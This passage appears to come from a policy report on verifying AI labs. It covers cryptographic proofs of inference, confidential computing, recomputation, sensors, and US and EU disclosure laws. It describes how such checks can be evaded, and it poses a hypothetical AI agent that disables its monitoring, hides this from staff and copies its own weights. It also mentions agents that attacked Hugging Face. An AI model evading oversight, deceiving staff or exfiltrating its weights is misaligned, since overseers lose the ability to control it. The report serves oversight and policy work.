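Sable, which came out the same month, makes different trade-offs. Solberg works for MoonMath.ai, the company behind Sable, so the comparison comes partly from a rival.

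| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Main model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights per token | Qwen2.5-32B, with 32 billion weights |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Computing cost relative to running the model | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check one proof | About 17 seconds | About 19 seconds |
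| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |
| What it checks by default | One token | The whole reply, including random choices and where it stops |

The two cost figures use different models, hardware and baselines, so they don't show that Sable is cheaper. Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens. Sable leaks a little information with each proof. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, and recommends Sable for open-weight models, whose weights are already public.

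FlashProve's default check is too narrow for the worked example. As Solberg explains, it confirms only one token, the one to which the committed model assigns the highest probability after the given text. An optional setting checks every token in a reply, but by a looser rule. Chatbots usually pick among likely tokens partly at random, and FlashProve doesn't check that choice. If a provider cuts a reply short, the proof still passes as a proof of the shorter reply.

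Both systems also prove a whole-number version of the model instead of the one companies normally run. FlashProve's version and the ordinary model differed on the most likely token at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at the lower rate, if the differences were independent, the two versions would match throughout a 100-token passage less than 0.1% of the time. A lab would have to sell the whole-number version or accept a looser check. Song objects that an honest provider running its usual software could then be unable to prove an honest answer.

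The whole-number version may be good enough to sell. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B predicted text somewhat worse than the original, but two newer Qwen models lost less than two percentage points on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. An auditor would still need to run the safety tests on the version that customers get.

The checking software could have mistakes too. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove the key properties of FlashProve's protocol. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise the paper, the Lean version and the working program all match. Someone has to check by hand that the Lean statements express the intended guarantees.

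### Proving only some of the answers

A lab that used FlashProve for every answer would need some 70 to 95 times as much computing power for the proofs as for the answers. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add only 7% to 9.5%. Customers or an auditor could choose which answers to check after receiving them, so the lab wouldn't know in advance when it had to be honest. If a fraction σ of the answers come from the wrong model, the chance that k random checks catch at least one is

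$$P = 1 - (1 - \sigma)^k$$

If 1% of a lab's answers are wrong, 300 spot checks have a 95% chance of catching it. If only one answer in 10,000 is wrong, the chance falls to 3%. Spot checks are therefore good at exposing a lab that routinely serves a cheaper model, but they will probably miss one that swaps models for a handful of customers.

Song applies the same formula inside a single answer. In FlashProve-Next, the provider runs its ordinary software, records the calculation, and proves randomly chosen pieces of it, with an allowance for rounding errors. By default, it is designed to catch cheating that affects at least half of the calculation or half of the tokens, so a provider could replace 49% of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and require roughly 6.6 times as much proving work. Song's most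 complete test took seven and a half minutes on a model with only 0.6 billion weights, so the method is far from ready for use on frontier models.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) scaled to a 70-billion-weight model by proving only a sample of the model's layers. The paper explicitly does not claim that checking a few layers authenticates a whole answer, and its prototype doesn't hide the weights.

### Chips that report what they ran

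Confidential computing takes much less computation than proving the arithmetic because it relies on hardware to verify the software. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes how this works. A security chip measures each stage of a computer's start-up and computes a hash of the result. A separate key server compares this hash with the one for the approved software and releases the key that decrypts the model's weights only if they match.

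This approach needs fewer resources, but the checker has to trust the chipmaker. According to Song, that means trusting the maker's master keys and built-in software, and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use.

Physical attacks on confidential computing are a bigger problem when outsiders use it to check a lab than when the lab uses it to protect itself from hackers, who are usually far away. A lab being checked may own the machine and have months alone with it. The AViD summary warns that current systems offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and recommends enclosures that prevent or at least record tampering. It adds that current systems are typically unsuitable for large-scale use with the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

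Anthropic also acknowledged that not all AI chips fully supported confidential computing, and planned to rely on its computing suppliers for physical security in the meantime. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, an auditor can already use hardware attestation to show that a smaller model ran in a controlled environment, within the limits the chipmaker declares.

Anthropic suggested that the program that loads the weights could run the model only with a signature from a safety classifier. This would have stopped the contractor traffic that bypassed Anthropic's biological-weapons filters, if the contractor platforms had used the same loader. A lab could then prove that the model wouldn't run without the filter, which is a much better claim than "our filters are on".

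### Running part of the training again

Proofs of how a model was trained are much less developed than proofs that it produced a given answer. Xia and colleagues cite a system that takes two to four minutes to prove one step of a light form of fine-tuning on models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself takes, and training a frontier model involves a huge number of full-sized steps.

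An inspector could instead repeat a sample of the work. During training, the lab saves copies of the weights and publishes a fingerprint of each copy and of the data used in between. If Wₜ is one saved copy and Dₜ is the next batch of data, the inspector runs the declared training program and checks whether

$$\lVert \text{Train}(W_t, D_t) - W_{t+1} \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The small allowance ε is needed because chips can get slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. At AViD, Roy Rinberg presented a prototype that handles this problem when an inspector regenerates a model's answers.

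Repeating 5% of the training takes roughly 5% more computing power. Suppose the lab divides its training into 1,000 segments and the inspector repeats 50 chosen at random. If the lab faked 300 segments, the inspector is almost certain to find at least one. If it secretly used forbidden biological data in a single segment, the inspector has only a 5% chance of finding it. Sampling works much better for checking the overall amount of training than for ruling out a small amount of dangerous data.

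Whoever repeats a lab's calculations to check them needs the weights and the data, so the lab has to trust that person or machine with its main secrets. One solution is to keep the inspector's computers inside the lab's data centre. Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, is piloting a system that records network traffic from a rack of Nvidia chips and repeats some of the calculations.

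Recomputation can also help check the claim that nobody is stealing a model's weights. A thief could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking model output. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose recording the random seed behind each answer, so that a checking computer can work out what the model should have written. Output containing hidden weights would look very suspicious when compared with that prediction.

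An auditor who only wants to know how well the finished model performs can skip the training history. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a proof that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose. For a 13-billion-weight model, proving the covered parts of one 512-token test took 131 seconds, and this time does not depend on how long the model was trained.

### Watching the computers from outside

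Sensors can give a rougher picture of a data centre without reading anything inside the chips. Training a model and using it to answer questions can draw power in different patterns, and AViD participants discussed early attempts to tell the two apart by their electricity use. Rough measurements are useful between rivals because they reveal fewer commercial secrets. They also don't depend on reports from chips controlled by the party being checked.

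An inspector could also fill a computer's spare memory with random data and then ask for randomly chosen pieces of it. If the computer still holds all the data, that memory has no room for a second, hidden model. At AViD, Mauricio Baker of the research institute RAND outlined a related approach that uses memory tests, or proofs that a computer has erased its memory, to establish what a data centre is doing.

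These methods need testing against people who are trying to cheat. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a set of H100 servers for such tests. A government-funded team attacks the checks and publishes the results, including failures, according to Amodo.

Each tool leaves the checker relying on somebody or something else.

| Tool | What it can show | What the checker must trust | Extra computing cost |
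|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The lab is tied to one exact set of weights | Cryptography | Under an hour per model for FlashProve |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Those weights produced this answer | Cryptography and the checking software | 70 to 95 times for each answer FlashProve proves |
| Confidential computing | Approved software ran on this chip | The chipmaker and the physical security of the building | Under 5% by the estimate in Google's pilot |
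| Recomputation | Sampled work matches the lab's records | Whoever repeats the work, and the completeness of the records | About the share repeated |
| Sensors | Power use or network traffic fits the declared work | The sensors and whoever maintains them | Little, but the site needs equipment and inspections |

Many of these methods weren't ready for large-scale use when *AViD Workshop 2026* appeared. Participants expected to combine several, so that an attacker who defeated one would still face the others. They considered evidence about training, such as how much computing power it used, a topic for future research.

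### Which safety claims a lab could prove

A claim can be proved only if it states the result of an agreed calculation. For example, a lab can prove that weights W gave answer y to input x, written f(W, x) = y. It can't prove that a model is safe, because nobody knows how to write safety as a calculation on the weights. If an auditor's test misses a dangerous ability, or the model recognises the test and behaves well, customers will get valid proofs that their answers came from the tested model, even though that model is dangerous. Gong and colleagues add that a proof doesn't show that a model does as much real computation as its advertised size implies.

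In late 2026, the tools can support a few useful claims, though mostly in prototypes:

- The weights behind an answer are the ones an outside evaluator tested. FlashProve comes closest for a large private model, within its limits on length and on which tokens it checks.
- A model with a given fingerprint produced a given set of answers, from which anyone who has the questions and the grading rules can calculate the test score.
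- A particular server started with approved software, which could include a filter. Confidential computing can show this if the model fits on suitable hardware and nobody has tampered with it.

Amodo wants to add claims about the lab's conduct, such as that its training follows agreed code and data. Such claims matter for any agreement to slow down AI development, and on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government to support work on tools for that purpose. A lab can't yet prove such a claim for a whole frontier training run. Other claims may never be provable this way. Whether managers followed the safety framework depends on what people knew and decided, so an auditor still has to read records and interview staff.

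A proof also covers only the computers and models that the lab includes. Proofs attached to every ChatGPT answer would have shown nothing about the experimental models whose agents attacked Hugging Face. If a lab puts sensors on nine data centres and trains its most dangerous model in a tenth, all nine can pass. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty with undeclared material. To find undeclared computers, an inspector would need chip sales records, electricity data and access to buildings, and a lab can refuse much of that unless a law or contract obliges it.

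## Laws and pledges that require disclosure

American state and European laws so far mostly require frontier labs to produce documents: a published safety policy, a report with each new model, and prompt notice to the authorities of serious incidents. None of these laws yet gives inspectors unrestricted access to a lab. Illinois will add a yearly audit in 2028, and Congress is considering bills that would go much further.

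### What three states and the EU require

California's SB 53 was the first American statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties apply only to "large frontier developers", the covered companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

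A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks and states how far outside evaluators took part. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the danger that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about such risks, so a developer that makes them now takes some legal risk.

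California's emergency services office receives some information that the public doesn't. Large developers send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if harm is imminent, as Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains. SB 53 sets no fixed tests or pass mark, so a company can comply with the law by following a weak framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents this as a deliberate first step, in which the state collects evidence for later regulation.

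New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same frameworks and model reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the law. The office can write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so New York may be able to clarify vague requirements without passing another law. The public can also report incidents to the office, which could be useful because Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police both held evidence of AI incidents before the labs had disclosed them.

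Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require outside audits. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party to check their compliance every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A compliance audit covers less than the audits Brundage and colleagues proposed. The value of a clean report will also depend on the audit's level of assurance.

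These laws affect developers well beyond the three states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says they cover any frontier developer whose models are accessible to users there, which means practically every major developer worldwide. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard.

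In the European Union, the AI Act sets the legal duties, and a voluntary code of practice gives developers of general-purpose models one way to show that they comply. The code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies that sign send their full safety framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, and publish summaries when needed to reduce the risk. They also agree to independent outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

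| | Who has the full duties | What the public gets | What only the authorities get | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Framework; report with each model | Incident reports; summaries of internal risks | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same companies | The same documents | Incident reports | New state office; Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
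| Illinois, from January 2027 | Much the same companies | Framework, from 2028 | Incident reports | Independent auditor, from 2028; Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU code and AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | Summaries, where needed | Full framework, model reports and incident reports | AI Office; outside evaluators | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

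The American fines are tiny for the companies that face them. A lab with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in under 11 minutes, while the maximum European fine for it would be $1.5 billion. In the United States, the bad publicity from a violation would probably cost a large lab more than the fine.

### An escaped agent and its deadlines

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on 1 March 2028, engineers at a large American lab discover that an AI agent has disabled part of its monitoring, hidden this from staff and copied the model's weights to a rented server. This happened during ordinary research, not a test, and nobody has been hurt.

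The lab must first decide whether this is a critical safety incident. In California, a model's deception counts if the model used it to undermine the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Suppose the lab's lawyers agree that this happened, and that the other authorities would count it too.

1. New York's deadline is 9 a.m. on 4 March, 72 hours after the discovery.
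2. If the lab sells the model in Europe and has signed the code, it must send the AI Office a first report by 6 March. The code allows five days for serious cybersecurity breaches and specifically includes models that copy out their own weights. The lab then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.
3. California's deadline is 16 March. If the agent had put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the lab would have had 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.
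4. Illinois also requires a report. At the next annual audit, the auditor could check whether the lab had followed the incident procedure in its own framework.

None of these reports has to be public. California exempts them from its public records law, and the state's emergency services office will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. The lab's customers might learn about a loss of control only much later, from a summary that doesn't name the company.

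Now suppose the agent hid nothing but escaped and broke into another company's computers. California counts a loss of control or a theft of weights as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The agents that attacked Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report them only if another part of the definition applied, such as the one on deception. The July text of the federal FRONTIER Act removed this condition and listed loss of control and unauthorised access to weights as incidents in themselves (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). That rule is better because regulators could learn from failures before anyone died.

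### Protection for staff who report problems

If managers decide not to report an incident to the authorities, an employee still might. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel and give employees who use it monthly updates on their reports.

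SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who came across a hidden incident report wouldn't qualify, and neither would an outside contractor who noticed that a biological-weapons filter was off. It also doesn't protect anyone who goes to a newspaper, although other laws might. Illinois has its own protections and confidential reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

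The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, as Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. That was a serious omission in a bill built around outside audits, because an auditor with a few months and a sample of the records will miss things that an engineer sees every day.

### What a lab may cut as a trade secret

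SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers that redact a document must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

This is stricter than voluntary publication, under which a lab can leave something out without telling anyone. But the company still decides what counts as a trade secret, and no outsider has to approve the redactions before publication. The Attorney General could later ask for the full text, but California's complaint about the redacted material it received from OpenAI suggests getting it may be slow. An auditor could check redactions much sooner. METR already has the right to say whether it thinks Anthropic's are justified, and a law could give every auditor the same right.

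Some companies object to disclosing much less sensitive information. In December 2025, xAI sued California over AB 2013, a separate law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI argued that the law would force it to give away trade secrets. Lists of data sources can have commercial value, but if a company keeps even a summary secret, the public can check very little.

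### Alleged breaches so far

A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Under SB 53, a lab can be fined for breaking its framework, which before the law was only a broken promise. Only the Attorney General can sue for a fine, so the group had to hope that the state would act. OpenAI appealed to ambiguous language in its framework, which suggests that the law favours labs that write vague rules for themselves.

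When California sued OpenAI in November, it relied on older laws that let it ask a court to stop risky testing. Such an order matters more to a company of OpenAI's size than a $1 million fine.

### The federal bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider this a remarkable political shift.

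Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers. A June draft would have had CAISI, the government's AI testing body, license "independent verification organizations" to audit developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July version would have required large developers to undergo an annual compliance audit and publish a framework covering catastrophic risks, the security of their weights and their internal use of models, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A revised version, which Trahan released in summary on 19 November, contains no binding federal safety standards, so it is the least prescriptive of the three.

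Fathom, which campaigns for licensed verifiers, praised the July bill as a way to build a competitive market for verification. Competition could improve the tests and lower their price. But if labs choose and pay their verifiers, the verifiers may also compete to be lenient, a long-standing problem with company auditors. A licence that the government can withdraw would help. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a provision that would also help, by requiring the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report every year on whether the verifiers remained independent of the labs.

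The July bill also took account of a developer's spending, as well as its revenue and computing power. This closes a gap in the state laws, whose heaviest duties don't apply to a company that spends billions on a powerful model and sells nothing. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, was worth $32 billion when its website had about 320 words, by the count in *Congress moves at tech pace*.

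Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the verification, as in FRONTIER. This would give outsiders real power, because a lab that refused to show its evidence couldn't release its model. But a release licence alone wouldn't cover a model that a lab kept for its own staff.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes furthest of the three and is the only one with a Republican backer. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improved and require a specified level of human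 oversight. Hashim and colleagues say these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would answer to the government, so a lab couldn't remove them for writing a critical report, the way Anthropic could remove METR. But the government would need enough qualified staff, who are already in short supply. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to come into force, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

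### The White House accord

The Trump administration has so far relied mainly on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, the president and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed a short accord. The companies promised to put internal controls on their models, monitor those controls, have an independent external auditor assess them, and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories also suggested in the accord that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

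It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. By 31 December, each company must form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each must set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies also haven't settled which "critical areas" the controls must monitor, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (2026, *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制*).

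So a company could keep every promise that has a deadline before its auditor had finished assessing anything. The auditor would report its findings to the board, and none of the four steps requires the company to publish them. The accord is still some progress, because directors who receive a critical report can't later claim they didn't know about the problems, and a court or Congress could ask to see the report. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

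A second voluntary scheme is hard to assess because the government hasn't published its rules. Under an executive order from June, the administration finalised a framework in early August for reviewing the most capable models before release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces the process to April, when the announcement of Mythos drew attention to the model's hacking abilities. Although the review is voluntary, labs have good reason to cooperate after Washington switched off Fable and Mythos. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to release the framework so that Congress and the public could examine it.

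The reported terms include a 30-day review during which the lab would hold the model in a high-security environment, log access in detail and limit its own employees' use. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) noted that these terms might address internal use, which many earlier proposals had missed. But the rules are private, so outsiders can't check whether a lab followed them.

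Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body, which could supply the common standard that auditors now lack. American stockbrokers already fund such a body, FINRA, which writes rules for its members and punishes those who break them. But FINRA works under a government regulator that can overrule it, and brokers can't opt out. A standards body for AI would need similar backing to discipline a large lab that disliked its decisions.

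### Rules for models the developer no longer controls

Disclosure laws don't prohibit open release. Under SB 53, developers must describe how they protect their *unreleased* weights from theft, and a company that releases a model's weights files the same framework and model report as one that sells access. The EU exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

Incident reporting works poorly for open models. A developer has to report the incidents it discovers, but the maker of an open model may discover fewer because it knows less about how people use the model. These laws also don't assign full responsibility to whoever alters a copy. Someone who removes a model's safeguards with a little fine-tuning hasn't trained a frontier model in any ordinary sense. European guidelines generally treat a person who modifies a model as its new provider only if the change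 used more than a third of the original training computation.

Liability is a larger worry for open developers. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed, argued that its shutdown and liability rules would end open release, because no company can switch off or answer for a stranger's copy. Its sponsors narrowed the shutdown rule to copies under the developer's control, but the argument over liability has returned with the SAFE AI Act. If N people run a model, each has a chance q of causing an accident in a year, and an average accident costs D, the developer's expected yearly bill is

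$$L = N q D$$

If 10,000 users each have a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing an accident, and each accident does $50 million in damage, the expected bill is $5 million a year. A company that sells access can cover this by adding $500 a year to each customer's price, and it can lower the risk by cutting off reckless customers. A developer that gives its model away can do neither, and its expected bill grows with every download.

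One answer is a safe harbour, a rule that protects developers from some lawsuits if they have met specified standards. SB 813, a California bill from 2025, proposed a legal defence in injury cases for developers certified by private bodies. For an open model, the standard could include a hostile fine-tuning test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss before release. A developer that passed would not be liable for what others later did to the model, unless it had hidden a bad result.

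But attackers keep improving their methods after the certificate is issued, while the weights stay the same. Complete immunity would also leave victims to cover their own losses. A cap on damages, backed by insurance, would probably be fairer, although insurers have little experience pricing this kind of risk.

Pre-release testing draws a similar complaint. A cautious regulator might reject most powerful open models because nobody can recall them once they are released. Even without rejections, uncertainty about the process could do some of the same harm to open models. Fortune reported that companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit models to the federal review, and that some feared customers would switch to "government-approved" closed models.

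Amodei and others have argued for testing open and closed models alike, and that is still the stronger position. An exemption for open models would let a lab avoid the test by publishing the weights, which it can't undo. Open models would have to pass without relying on safeguards that users can remove, so more of them would fail. A regulator could limit the harm to open development by exempting any model that adds little to what people can already download.

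### Whether the leading labs are writing their own rules

In October 2025, the month after Anthropic endorsed SB 53, David Sacks accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy", meaning that it used fear to get rules that would burden its smaller competitors. The law gives this charge little support, since its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A $1 million audit, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' guess for their second level of assurance, would cost a company at that threshold 0.2% of its revenue.

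A better version of the charge is that the leading labs get rules they already satisfy. They had published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, and the law lets each company set its own thresholds. The accord's six signatories agreed on its deadlines in a meeting with the administration, while smaller developers can't read the rules of the federal review. None of this shows bad faith, and lawmakers in a new field have to start with existing practices. But a lab's support for such rules is weak evidence that it is careful.

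Support for the stronger parts of the federal bills would be more informative, because those parts could burden a leading lab. When the June draft proposed licensed auditors, industry complained about an "aggressive auditing regime" and about having to share data. A lab that wanted to be believed could accept both now by letting someone else choose its auditor under the White House accord and publishing the auditor's findings.
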